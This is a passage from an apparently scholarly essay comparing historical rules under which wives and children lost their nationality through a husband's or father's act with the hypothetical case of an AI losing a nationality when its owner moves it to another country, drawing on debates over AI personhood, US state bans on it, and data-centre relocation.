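- The child must keep the nationality if one parent is still a national.
- A parent without parental authority over the child must not be able to cause the loss.
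- The authorities must hear the child first, if necessary through a special guardian.
- If the parent has voluntarily acquired another nationality, a child who lives in the country concerned or elsewhere in the EU must keep the old one.
- If the parent has lost the nationality by living abroad, a child who lives in the country or elsewhere in the EU must keep it.

These conditions would have prevented most of the losses described so far. Don Chapman, one of the Lost Canadians, would have kept his citizenship because his mother kept hers. A British boy who stayed in Liverpool with his mother would have remained British when his father naturalised abroad.

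Requiring a hearing would change the law most, because a child could then no longer lose her nationality automatically. Someone would first have to notice that she was about to lose it, tell her and listen to her answer. For this requirement, De Groot and Vink rely on a Council of Europe recommendation that officials should take account of children's wishes in nationality cases, and should treat a child as able to express them by the age of 14 at the latest. A guardian would have to speak for a baby, without knowing what the child would later want.

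Even if a country met all six conditions, a child could lose her nationality if neither parent was still a national, the family lived outside the EU, she had another nationality, and she had been given a hearing. Her connection with her old country might well be weak. But De Groot and Vink conclude that a fair rule would need such detailed safeguards that states should not extend the loss to children at all.

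Finland shows how a state can end unused nationalities without relying on the parents. After young Finns born abroad turn 18, officials write to those who have another nationality and have not lived in Finland long enough. They can keep their Finnish nationality by giving written notice before they turn 22, and the authorities cannot refuse. Those who do not reply can lose it, but according to the CJEU note, their children do not lose it with them.

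## Does an AI have a nationality to lose, and what would a move abroad change?

Unlike the wives and children who lost a nationality through someone else's act, an AI has no nationality to lose. Saudi Arabia is the only state to have announced that an AI had its nationality, and it does not seem to have changed its law. Only a person can have a nationality, and the law does not yet regard any AI as a person. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that AI systems count as objects wherever the law has ruled on the question. An object cannot hold rights or owe duties, so when a self-driving car injures someone, the courts look for a driver or a company to hold liable.

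An AI is not stateless in the legal sense either, because the treaties on statelessness protect only people. If an owner moved an AI to another country today, it would still be an object, subject to that country's property law.

### Sophia, the robot citizen

Sophia is a humanoid robot that the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics built in 2015. In October 2017 Saudi Arabia announced at a conference in Riyadh that it had granted the robot citizenship and claimed to be the first nation to do so, according to DW's *Saudi Arabia grants robot citizenship* (2017). The American journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin, who was moderating a panel, gave the audience the news by telling Sophia that it had "been awarded the first Saudi citizenship for a robot," according to Oman Observer's *Saudi first to grant a robot citizenship* (2017).

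The news report *Saudi Arabia grants citizenship to a robot for the first time ever* says an official press release confirmed the announcement, and describes the grant as an attempt to promote the country as a place to develop AI. Critics pointed out that many people in Saudi Arabia had fewer rights than the robot had apparently just received.

Saud Qahtani, an adviser to the Saudi royal court, called the nationality and passport a symbolic gesture to present Neom, a planned $500 billion development (Weeportal, 2017). His description is the best evidence of what the grant meant, and it is probably accurate. A speech at an investment conference or a press release does not turn an object into a legal person, and Sophia would have had to be one to hold a right to live in Saudi Arabia or call on Saudi diplomats for help. Sorkin's words did not prevent Hanson Robotics from selling the robot, dismantling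 it or shipping it abroad as goods. Eight years later, Alexander and colleagues still found no legal system that had ruled AI to be anything but an object.

### Two kinds of legal person

Before a state could give an AI a nationality, it would have to decide what kind of person the AI was. Alexander and colleagues distinguish fictional persons, such as companies, from natural persons, such as human beings. The law creates companies and can dissolve them when policy requires, but it only recognises that human beings exist and have rights. They regard the categories as mutually exclusive, so a legislature could not start an AI off as a kind of company and later upgrade it to a natural person.

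An AI's nationality would be more secure if the law treated the AI as a natural person rather than a fictional one. A state has wide freedom to change the rights of the fictional persons it creates, but international law restricts far more tightly what it may do to natural persons. A state may withdraw a natural person's legal identity (the official recognition that she exists as a person) only if she keeps one elsewhere, and it generally may not withdraw her nationality if that would make her stateless. An AI would need to be a natural person to benefit from the protections that wives and children gained in the twentieth century.

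Alexander and colleagues would leave today's chatbots as objects, but they tentatively favour natural personhood for a limited class of future systems with humanlike abilities. Their argument is about keeping the law coherent and does not depend on whether such systems can suffer. People may want to marry a companion robot, leave it money or set it free, and none of these is possible with an object. They also expect countries to answer such questions differently. An AI moved abroad could then go from being a person to being property, which would be a much greater change than becoming a foreigner.

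### The dispute over AI personhood

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleague Carl Shulman suggest that some artificial minds could have moral or political claims. They start from the view that consciousness depends on the computations a system performs, not on what it is made of. They think two beings that function the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they are made of cells or silicon, and whether they were born or built. They put these propositions forward tentatively and say it is not obvious whether present AIs are conscious.

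This argument supports moral consideration for some AIs, but it does not show that they have a nationality. A tourist has the same moral status as the citizens of the country she is visiting, yet she cannot vote there or insist on staying. To claim a nationality, an AI would also need a connection with a particular state.

Bostrom and Shulman accept that the law may have practical reasons to treat beings of equal moral status differently. In their example, someone has illegally copied minds in large numbers, and a state might limit the copies' political power so that nobody gains by making more. They think once people can mass-produce minds to support any cause, societies will have to regulate that production or modify "one person, one vote".

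A second argument for AI rights is about human safety. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect advanced AI systems to pursue goals that people do not share, and fear that the resulting conflict could become violent. They think existing law makes violence more likely. Their proposals, which do not depend on AI being conscious, include letting such systems own property and make contracts. But an AI would not need a nationality to do either, since foreigners can do both in most countries.

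Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), mostly at the AI company Google DeepMind, separate the elements of personhood more explicitly. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, they treat it as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer for various reasons, especially to solve practical problems of governance, and argue that a society can confer some of these without the others. On this view, a state could make an AI answerable in its courts without letting it vote, and nationality would be another element it could grant or withhold.

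The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, oppose nearly all such rights. In *The Rights Monster* (2026), they argue that a being deserves the rights of a natural person only if it has a unified conscious experience that lasts over time and can be good or bad for it. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, given their architecture. They add that even conscious networks would not have the right kind of consciousness for personhood, partly because the most advanced systems increasingly work as swarms rather than as individuals.

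They also object to treating AIs as companies. A company run entirely by machines could accumulate property and influence, and they think almost any right granted to AI would lead towards further rights until humans lost control. They want natural persons to stay in control of AI systems and courts to be able to read the reasons for an AI's decisions. But they do not rule out artificial consciousness. Hoel (2026) summarises the paper in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* and writes that it would be wrong to exclude AI just because it runs on silicon.

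Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), however, argue in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* that machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. If they are right, an owner who made an AI lose its nationality by moving it abroad would not have wronged the AI, though the move might still harm the people who relied on it. Ehrett (2026), who is also critical, says in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* that American law traditionally reserved personhood rights such as free speech for human beings because of beliefs about their created nature. But he expects pressure to extend some form of personhood to AI, since lawyers could argue by analogy with companies.

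The ease of copying is a more serious objection to citizenship than to narrower rights, because a company that wanted ten thousand more voters could start ten thousand more copies of a model. A limited right to make contracts would not carry that risk. Hoel and Aguirre's point about swarms matters even to people who reject their view of consciousness, because a state cannot register a national unless it can tell where one individual ends and the next begins.

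Neither side of the debate over AI personhood is proposing to make today's chatbots citizens. In *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026), the lawyer Heather Alexander and the researcher Lucius Caviola oppose a permanent ban, but they think current language models probably should not receive personhood. They want lawmakers to leave the question open for more advanced systems. Several American states have already ruled out AI personhood.

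### American laws against AI personhood

Idaho passed the first law against AI personhood in 2022. According to Alexander and Caviola, AI was almost an afterthought in a debate mainly about whether nature and animals should have legal rights. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) provides that a government body "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" artificial intelligence. The ban also includes land, weather, plants and astronomical objects.

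Tennessee became the fourth state with such a law in April 2026. The bill-tracking website FastDemocracy summarises the law as excluding AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code.

Alexander and Caviola count twelve states where legislators have introduced such bills since 2022. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Recent bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin go further than the earlier laws by declaring that AI systems are not sentient and listing things an AI may not do, such as marry, own property or hold office in a company.

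In September 2026 Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative from Lexington, proposed a law for Kentucky. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that the law would confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it as a shield from criminal liability. The second part seems to be the main purpose. Buczek (2026), in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, describes the aim as ensuring that people do not escape responsibility for a crime just because they used AI to commit it.

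Other sponsors have religious reasons or want to protect the status of humans. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored the Ohio bill, has cited the doctrine that only human beings are made in the image of God, and said that a talking donkey would still not be human. The law review article *Legal Personhood of Potential People* quotes Tammy Nichols, who introduced the Idaho law, as saying that "we don't want our children to be inferior to artificial intelligences". Many of the bills are worded almost identically, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a longer study of them, and they have met virtually no organised opposition.

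The concern about liability is reasonable, but it does not require banning personhood. As the summary points out, courts can already hold a developer, an owner and a user responsible for the same harm. A rule like the second part of Camuel's proposal, that using AI is no defence to a crime, would deal with the problem directly. The declarations about sentience are harder to defend, because a legislature cannot settle a scientific question by voting.

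Alexander and Caviola expect the four laws to have little immediate effect, since AI systems had no rights to lose. The laws mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative. They do not decide who is an American citizen, which is a matter for federal law. But if another country made an AI its citizen and the owner then moved it to Utah, the state's courts would apparently still have to treat it as an object, because the Utah statute forbids them to recognise legal personhood as well as to grant it.

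A company may offer a way around the bans. Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent could run by itself. Alexander and Caviola note that the existing bans do not address whether a nonperson can run a corporation. An AI in charge of such a company could sign contracts and hold property in the company's name, though the AI itself would remain an object.

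### Three facts that could tie an AI to a state

If a state decided to give some AIs its nationality, its law would need a connecting factor, and the ones it uses for people do not fit AIs well. An AI has no birthplace in the ordinary sense, no parents and no home.

The place of hosting is the closest equivalent to residence, and it is a practical one because a state can enforce its law against machines on its own territory. But the owner chooses where to host an AI and may choose several places at once. A company that rents computers from a cloud provider might know only the region where its AI runs, and could change that region for reasons unrelated to the AI, such as the price of electricity.

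Giving an AI its owner's nationality would work like descent from a parent, or like the old rule that gave a wife her husband's nationality. The owner's nationality is easy to establish when a single company owns the weights and has its registered office in one country. It is much harder to establish for a joint venture, or for a model whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download and run. The rule would also make an AI's nationality depend on who held the shares or signed the contract of sale, which indicates little about what the AI does or where.

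The place of training or first operation is the nearest thing an AI has to a birthplace, and nobody can change it later. It would also suit existing registration systems, because the United Nations definition of legal identity, which Alexander and colleagues quote, relies on details such as name and place and date of birth. But developers may divide training between data centres in different countries, or train a general model in one country and adapt it for a particular job in another. The law would have to specify which stage counted, and whether an adapted model was a new AI or the old one with more training.

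The place where an AI was trained can also be a poor guide to its present connections. An American company might train a model in Iowa for a hospital in Osaka, which then runs it on its own computers and uses it only in Japanese. If an AI can have the kind of attachments described in *Nottebohm*, nearly all of this model's would be in Japan.

Of the three factors, only the place of hosting necessarily changes when an owner moves an AI abroad. Someone would have to record whichever factor the law relied on. Hoel and Aguirre recommend a register of AI systems to stop owners from using them to avoid liability. A state that rejected their view of personhood could use the same register to record where each AI was trained, who owned it and where it was running.

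### How an owner moves an AI

To move an AI from a local data centre to Iceland, a company in Montreal would first have its engineers copy the weights, over a network or on physical drives. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The engineers would check that the copy matches the original exactly. They would also copy the software that runs the model, the standing instructions the company gives it and any records of earlier conversations it uses.

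Next they load the weights into the memory of computers in Iceland, start the model and test it. For now the AI runs in both countries. The engineers then redirect the company's users by changing which computers answer at the internet address where the users' apps send requests. They might send a small share to Iceland first and the rest a few days later. A user in Montreal might notice a slightly longer delay, or nothing at all.

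Finally, the company decides whether to delete the copy in Montreal, store it as a backup or keep it running too.

Moving an AI abroad does not change its weights, so it keeps the same abilities and tends to respond in the same way. Small numerical differences between types of computer can alter individual answers, but they do not make it a different model. The AI also cannot detect the move unless someone tells it or it has access to information about its surroundings.

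The move changes which courts and officials have direct power over the machines. Police in Iceland could now seize them, and an Icelandic court could order the data centre to shut them down or preserve the evidence on them. Officials in Quebec could no longer do any of this directly, but they would still have power over the company because it remains in Montreal. A Canadian court could order the company to switch off the AI in Iceland or bring back a copy, and could fine it for refusing.

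The engineers make a second copy of the AI abroad, and then they may destroy the one in Montreal. The process resembles emigration only if the company deletes the old copy. Bostrom and Shulman compare transferring a mind between computers to teleportation. They think such a transfer can preserve what matters to the mind about survival, and need not be morally objectionable if the mind consents. But none of the four steps here involves asking the AI for its consent.

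Consent to a transfer would also not be consent to its legal consequences, just as Ethel Mackenzie's consent to marry was not consent to lose her citizenship. An AI capable of consent might agree to run on faster computers in Iceland without agreeing to become a foreigner in Canada.

How much the owner destroys by deleting the old copy depends on what the owner copied first. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) distinguishes permanent deletion from a reversible suspension that stores a system's weights and its state, meaning the information it is working with when it stops. The paper is about shutting down dangerous systems that have rights, and it concludes that the law would nearly always permit suspension but might not permit deletion. The distinction is also useful for relocation. If the company copies both the weights and the state before it deletes anything in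 Montreal, the AI can continue in Iceland from where it stopped. If the company copies only the weights, the AI loses whatever it was doing and any memory stored outside the weights.

### One model in several countries

Many owners run the same model in several countries at once, so they never have to choose between an old location and a new one. A company with customers on three continents can load identical weights in Virginia, Ireland and Singapore so each request travels a shorter distance. It can start more copies when demand rises and stop them a few hours later. A conversation that begins in Ireland might continue in Virginia if the Irish computers are busy.

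A nationality law would then have to define the national. If it was the set of weights, one AI would be present in all three countries, and closing the Irish data centre would not move it anywhere. If each running copy counted separately, thousands of nationals could appear and disappear in a day. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies might hold some rights and responsibilities jointly, as an older person answers for what she did when younger. They also think that if a program is conscious, running it twice produces twice as much conscious experience, so treating the copies as one legal person would not show that only one mind was at stake.

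Alexander and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by limiting their proposal to systems that are "suitably individuated", meaning distinct enough to identify as individuals. A robot with one body and its own memory might qualify, but a chatbot that answers millions of people from interchangeable computers probably would not. It is also unclear what emigrating would mean for such a chatbot.

### Manus and China's draft export controls

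Governments have begun to control the movement of AI across borders, though none has done so to protect an AI's nationality. The best-known recent case is Manus, which makes AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). The company moved from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta then bought it for $2 billion.

China blocked the deal, and the companies had to reverse it. From the start of June 2026, Meta barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). In August, Manus cancelled the acquisition and prepared to operate independently again, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

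Singapore did not object to China's decision about a company based in Singapore. In July a Singaporean minister, Chee Hong Tat, said that the decision had not violated local law and that it is up to a technology company's home government, not Singapore, to decide whether the company may relocate to Singapore, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026).

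Chee's position resembles the old doctrine that nobody could give up their allegiance without the government's consent. China continued to assert control over a company that had already left, which is the opposite of what the United States did to Mackenzie, who became a foreigner without leaving home. A government that regards AI as important to national security has a reason to keep control of it.

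But the dispute was about a company and its technology. Nobody had to decide whether the Manus agent was Chinese or Singaporean, because it was property throughout. The case shows that an owner that moves abroad may still be subject to its former government, but it doesn't settle what would happen to an AI that had a legal status of its own.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which concern models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not giving foreigners access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules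 and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

The draft therefore distinguishes between moving an AI and moving its users' requests. A company in Shanghai could let customers in Singapore use a restricted model over the internet without being subject to the controls. The controls would apply if the company copied the model's weights to a data centre in Singapore and ran them there, even if customers could not tell the difference.

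## Would an owner's move repeat the loss that wives and children suffered?

An owner who moved an AI abroad would cause the same loss of nationality only if some law made the AI's nationality depend on where it runs or who owns it. Copying an AI's weights to another country does not by itself change anyone's legal status. Likewise, Ethel Mackenzie would have remained an American after her wedding if Congress had not passed the Act of 1907.

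The comparison seems to be new, although several authors have written about citizenship for machines. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) included a right to a nationality, inspired by Saudi Arabia's announcement about Sophia, in its list of possible rights for machines. *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligence* assumes that countries will one day make robots like Sophia citizens, and considers which rights they would need. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's page on AI and the right to a nationality quotes the 1957 convention on married women, but has only a placeholder for the analysis.

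No author seems to have asked whether an AI could lose its nationality through its owner's act, as wives and children did through the act of a husband or father, so the argument below is new and untested. Alexander and colleagues come closest. They describe how an AI could gain citizenship once a state had recognised it as a natural person, and they mention the former status of women and children as an example of incoherent law.

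### Four cases compared

The bride in the table is an American whose marriage to a foreigner falls under the Act of 1907. The wife and the child are British, and the Naturalization Act 1870 governs both cases. The AI's case is hypothetical. It assumes a hosting rule, a law that gives an AI the nationality of the country it is currently running in.

| | Bride of 1907 | Wife whose husband naturalises | Child taken abroad | AI moved by its owner |
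|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The bride and her husband | The husband | The father | The owner |
| What triggers the loss | The wedding | The husband's naturalisation | The father's naturalisation, the child's residence in the new country and the child's own naturalisation there | The AI no longer runs in the country |
| Consent | To the marriage, but not to the loss | None required | None required | None required |
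| Replacement nationality | Only if the husband's country grants it | Only if the husband's new country grants it | Always | Only if the new host country grants it |
| Right to resume | When the marriage ends, by registering with a consul or living in the United States | As a widow, by applying after five years' residence or Crown service | Automatic if the father regains his and the child joins him before 21; otherwise by applying as an adult | Automatic if the owner moves the AI back; none that the AI can use itself |

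The AI's position is most like the wife's. Her husband could change her nationality repeatedly, and under a hosting rule an owner could do the same to an AI. Most people's nationality is more secure because it comes from a fact that cannot change, such as where they were born or who their parents were.

In one respect an owner would have more power than a Victorian husband, because an owner could make an AI lose its nationality without losing their own. A British husband or father had to give up his own nationality before his family could lose theirs. If he took them to New York and never became an American, they all stayed British. This requirement was a weak safeguard, since plenty of men were willing to become Americans, but it meant that the person who caused the loss shared it. Only the bride of 1907 lost her nationality while her husband gave up nothing.

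### An AI moves from country A to country B

Suppose country A has recognised an AI as a person and made it a national. A company registered in A trained the AI there and still runs it there. To save money on electricity, the company copies the AI to a data centre in country B, checks that the copy works and deletes the original. The company stays in A, and B has the same nationality law as A.

Whether the AI is still a national of A depends on which connecting factor the law uses. The law could look at where the AI was trained, where it is hosted, its owner's nationality, or where the people it affects are located. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) includes the last of these among the facts that could decide which country's law an AI should follow, and a legislature could also use it to decide nationality. The table gives the result of the basic move and then changes one fact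 at a time.

| Connecting factor | The basic move | A copy keeps running in A | B grants AIs no nationality | The company also sells the AI to a buyer in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of training | Keeps A's nationality | Both copies have A's nationality | Keeps A's nationality | Keeps A's nationality |
| Place of hosting | Loses A's, gains B's | One AI with both nationalities, or two AIs with one each | Loses A's and becomes stateless | Loses A's, gains B's |
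| Owner's nationality | Keeps A's nationality | Both copies have A's nationality | Keeps A's nationality | Loses A's, gains B's |
| Location of its users | Keeps A's nationality while its users are in A | Depends on which users each copy serves | Keeps A's nationality while its users are in A | Depends on whom the buyer serves |

In the basic move, the AI loses its nationality only under the hosting rule, because that rule requires the AI to remain hosted in A. A could instead treat the place of hosting like a birthplace. It would give its nationality to any AI running there on the day of registration, and the AI would keep that nationality wherever it went later.

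Under the hosting rule, the AI would lose A's nationality when the company deleted the originals. Until then, it would be running in both countries and might have both nationalities. If the company kept a backup on a drive in A, the law would have to specify whether storage counts as hosting. If storage counts, an owner could preserve an AI's nationality for the price of a drive. If it doesn't, the AI would become a foreigner while a complete copy of its weights remained in A.

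If the owner keeps a copy running in A, it is harder to say whether anyone has lost a nationality. If the law treats the weights as the national, the AI keeps A's nationality. If the law treats each running copy as a separate national, the copy in A is unaffected and the copy in B never had A's nationality to lose. The copy in B is then more like a child born abroad than a child whose father took him there.

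If B grants AIs no nationality and, like Utah, does not recognise them as persons, the AI would be property there. B might instead recognise the AI as a person but reserve nationality for human beings. The AI would then be stateless, B could stop it from running there, and A would have no duty to take it back. Article 15 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the Rutgers page quotes, says that "everyone has the right to a nationality", but governments would probably disagree about whether "everyone" includes an AI.

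If nationality follows the owner, the AI becomes a foreigner when the two companies complete the sale, even if the buyer leaves it running on the same computers near A's capital. This is the closest parallel to Mackenzie, who became a foreigner without leaving California. A rule based on where an AI is hosted could have a similar effect on a robot. Alexander and colleagues repeat the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1981 question about who has jurisdiction over a robot whose body is in one place while a server elsewhere supports its thinking. If the company moved that server to B, a robot that had never left one kitchen in A could become a foreigner in A.

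All these results assume that the AI in B is the same one that ran in A. Alexander and Simon leave open whether an AI would keep its identity if someone ran the same weights and state on a different server. If it would not, the company ended the existence of one of A's nationals when it deleted the originals, and the AI in B is a new one. It would be odd to call that a loss of nationality, because the AI that held the nationality no longer exists.

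Whichever rule applied, A's government would keep some control over the AI through the company. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, describes two grounds for state jurisdiction. The territorial principle covers what happens in a state's territory or has substantial effects there. The nationality principle covers a state's own people and companies, even abroad. Some governments, including China's, have used it to demand data from their companies wherever the data is stored.

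Under a hosting rule, then, A could still have the AI shut down but would no longer have to protect it or let it return. The UK Parliament's *The Naturalization Act 1870* was similarly one-sided, since under section 15 someone who became an alien remained liable for anything he had done before.

### Less protection than a child had in 1870

The same Act's rule for children would have protected the AI in this example, because a child ceased to be British only after all three events in the table had happened. If the owner takes the father's place, the rule does not apply to the basic move, because the company is still registered in A. Even if the company gave up that registration and became a company of B, the AI would keep A's nationality until B gave it a new one.

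A pure hosting rule has only one condition, which corresponds to the child's residence abroad. It would therefore protect an AI less than the law protected a six-year-old in 1870. The difference matters most when B grants no nationality, because the AI could then become stateless, which the Act prevented for the child.

Children also grew up, and later laws on their nationality let them choose, at about 21, between the old nationality and the new one. An AI has no age at which it clearly becomes able to decide for itself. It may never be more capable than on the day its owner first runs it, or it may become more capable with each round of training. A legislature that wanted to give AIs a similar choice would have to pick a test of maturity, and the owner might be able to keep an AI from ever passing it.

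### Do the old justifications apply to an AI?

The Supreme Court decided against Mackenzie on the argument that she had consented. That argument does not apply when an owner simply moves an AI abroad, because Mackenzie had at least chosen to marry, while the AI has done nothing and may not know that it has moved.

The argument would have more force if an AI had asked to go. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that sentient digital minds should, at a minimum, be able to express their interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons and say that they want to leave their circumstances. An AI with these abilities might ask for a transfer to B, perhaps to work with researchers there, and would then resemble a voluntary emigrant. But even under the Act of 1907, a native-born American who emigrated stayed a citizen until he naturalised abroad or swore allegiance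 to another country, and an AI that asks to run on different computers has done neither.

Family unity is a poor argument for a hosting rule, because the rule can give different nationalities to an owner and an AI that once shared one. When a company that is a national of A moves its AI to B, the company remains a national of A while the AI becomes a national of B. A rule based on the owner's nationality would keep their nationalities the same, but it is hard to see what they would gain. A husband and wife with different nationalities risked being unable to live in the same country, but a company can run an AI from another continent, as many already do.

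The old worry about loyalty applies better to AIs. Officials in the First World War assumed, with little evidence, that a woman's loyalty followed her husband's. But an owner can retrain an AI, and could make it favour one country over another. If a company in a hostile state bought one of A's AI nationals, A's government would have good reason to worry about what the AI might do with a vote or a security clearance.

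This is a reason to restrict what the AI may do, and perhaps to block the sale, but it does not require A to withdraw its nationality. Withdrawal would not remove the danger, because a foreign AI can also spy. The worry also does not support a hosting rule, because a company can be loyal to A while running its AI abroad, or hostile while running it in A.

The argument that parents should decide for their children depends on a parent's duty to act in the child's interest. Parents do not always fulfil this duty, but courts can intervene when they fail badly, and most people who emigrate with their children believe that the children will benefit. An owner may have no such duty to an AI. A company's directors generally owe their duties to the company, and those duties may require them to look for a cheaper or less regulated data centre. It is also unclear whether an AI that counted as a person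 could have an owner, since the law forbids slavery.

A father who emigrated often gained from his new life, but he seldom gained anything from his son's ceasing to be British. An AI's owner may profit from the loss of nationality itself. Alexander and Simon think that an AI recognised as a person would probably have a right not to be permanently deleted. They also mention a possible right to the energy it needs, though they do not necessarily endorse it. Both rights could be expensive for an owner, who might move the AI to a country that recognised neither. If the AI remained a national of A, A could complain to B about its treatment. Under a hosting rule, the move would end A's standing to complain, which would benefit the owner.

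Some owners have accepted limited duties towards their AIs. Alexander and Simon report that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists, citing the models' welfare as one reason. This protects a model from deletion, but a company could keep such a promise in any country, so it does not prevent the model from becoming a foreigner.

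The law has never let parents do whatever they want to their children on the grounds that the children would not exist without them. An owner might make the same argument about an AI. Alexander and Simon cite the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who rejects a similar argument for letting creators terminate AIs at will. The comparison with parents would be stronger if someone other than the owner had to act for the AI. Alexander and Simon propose letting AIs name agents in advance to represent them at hearings about suspension, and an agent could in principle also speak for an AI before a move.

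### Objections to the comparison

#### An AI may have no interests to harm

Losing a nationality cannot harm an AI that feels nothing and wants nothing, and this may well describe every AI now running. In the survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), 66 experts gave a median estimate of 90 per cent that digital minds are possible in principle. The respondents were not a neutral sample, since many reported ties to online communities with a strong interest in AI. In any case, a mind that is possible in principle may be a long way off, so the survey gives little reason to think that moving an AI today could wrong it.

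Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue in *Artificial Persons* (2026) that an AI could be a person without feeling anything. They use the political philosopher John Rawls's account, in which a person must have the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good, roughly a view of what is worth pursuing. They think an AI without sentience could in principle have both capacities, although they doubt that any present system does. Suppose such an AI had devoted itself to advising tenants in A, and a change of nationality disqualified it from appearing in A's courts. The loss would defeat its main purpose even if it felt no disappointment.

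Many philosophers would deny that losing its nationality harms an AI, because they think nothing can be good or bad for a being without feelings. But a country that had made an AI its national would already have decided that the AI could hold rights. It might be right to change its mind, but its reason would apply to all such AIs, not only those whose owners had moved them. The objection is therefore a good argument against giving AIs a nationality but a poor one for taking it away when they move.

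Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would not simply give artificial persons the same rights as humans. They point to differences in what makes each the same individual over time, what each needs to continue existing, and why each would cooperate with others. An AI might not need the protections that a stateless human needs most, such as a place to sleep or papers to cross a border. It would need somewhere to run and a government willing to stop others from deleting it.

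#### The owner trained its preferences

An AI that says it does not mind moving to B may say so because its owner trained it to. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI with a mind much like an ordinary adult's, whose maker does not let her develop or express political views, to avoid angering users. If someone asked Emma whether she wanted to remain a citizen of A, her answer might only reflect her maker's policy.

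An owner might retrain an AI to want a move just to get its agreement, which is a serious problem for any rule that relies on that agreement. Parents also shape what their children want, but they can't make a child want to emigrate the night before the family leaves. Retraining an AI might take much less time than raising a child. A government could also train an AI to object. Neither agreement nor objection would be good evidence of what the AI wanted unless someone independent could check how it had come to give that answer.

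The loss could still be harmful despite this objection. People also get their attachment to a country largely from their upbringing, and few would call it worthless for that reason. If an AI's consent is unreliable, that is a reason not to make its nationality depend on consent. A nationality based on the place of training would avoid the problem, because the AI would keep it without anyone having to ask for its consent.

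#### The comparison may demean women and children

Mackenzie was a capable adult whom the law treated as an extension of her husband, and the 1870 Act classed wives with infants and "lunatics". Listing such women beside software in a table could repeat the insult. The comparison also sets real losses beside a hypothetical one, since the government deported Lillian Larch and three of her children, while no AI has ever lost a nationality.

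The objection is right about one use of the comparison. Women won independent nationality because they had always been able to decide for themselves and the law had wrongly ignored it, so their success is not evidence that an AI has the same ability. Alexander and colleagues come close to that inference when they cite the extension of rights to women as a precedent for including nonhuman persons. In their Canadian example, women could vote in federal elections from 1918 but did not count as "persons" who could sit in the Senate until a court ruling in 1929. That history shows that lawyers can read old words more broadly, but not that those words should cover an AI.

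This comparison is between legal rules for what happens when one party's act changes another's nationality. It does not require AIs to be like wives or children in any other way. The history is useful because legislatures applied several versions of such a rule to real people and found out where each went wrong. Treating the women's objections as sound does not disrespect them, but anyone who uses the comparison should make clear that the case for their equality never depended on what anyone thinks about machines.

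#### A mind that runs in many places has no single home

Owners often run one model in several countries at once. Alexander and colleagues point out that even a single running copy may use machines in several cities or countries. Under a hosting rule, such an AI could change nationality while writing a sentence, or have several nationalities at once.

This objection succeeds for ordinary chatbots. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar raise a related doubt about whether a copy that runs for only a few minutes could be a person, since the abilities they have in mind belong to someone who exercises them over a whole life. A law could still give the whole model the nationality of the place where its developer trained it, but that nationality would not be connected to a home.

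The objection does not apply to every possible AI. Alexander and Simon suggest that identity would be easier to establish for a robot that cannot be backed up and whose own hardware holds its long-term memory, does all of its thinking and does none for any other system. Such a robot would be in one place at a time, so its owner could not move it by copying files and would have to take it abroad by ship or plane, as a parent takes a child. If A's law ended its nationality at the border, the robot would lose it much as the children did, except that B might not give it a new one.

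## Do laws on domicile, slavery, ships or companies fit an owned AI better?

An AI could lose its nationality when its owner moves it abroad if nationality depends on where the AI is hosted. Moving abroad did not by itself change a Victorian family's nationality, and husbands and fathers did not own their wives and children in the way a company owns software. Laws on domicile, slavery, ships and companies are closer to the AI case on one or both of these points. The law on child abduction deals directly with people who move someone else to gain a legal advantage.

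### Domicile

Everyone always has exactly one domicile, or legal home, according to *Domicile of a Married Woman in Relation to Divorce* (1928), an article in the Canadian Bar Review. A man could change his domicile by settling in another country and intending to stay, without applying to anyone or giving up his nationality. His wife's domicile changed with his, even if she had not left home.

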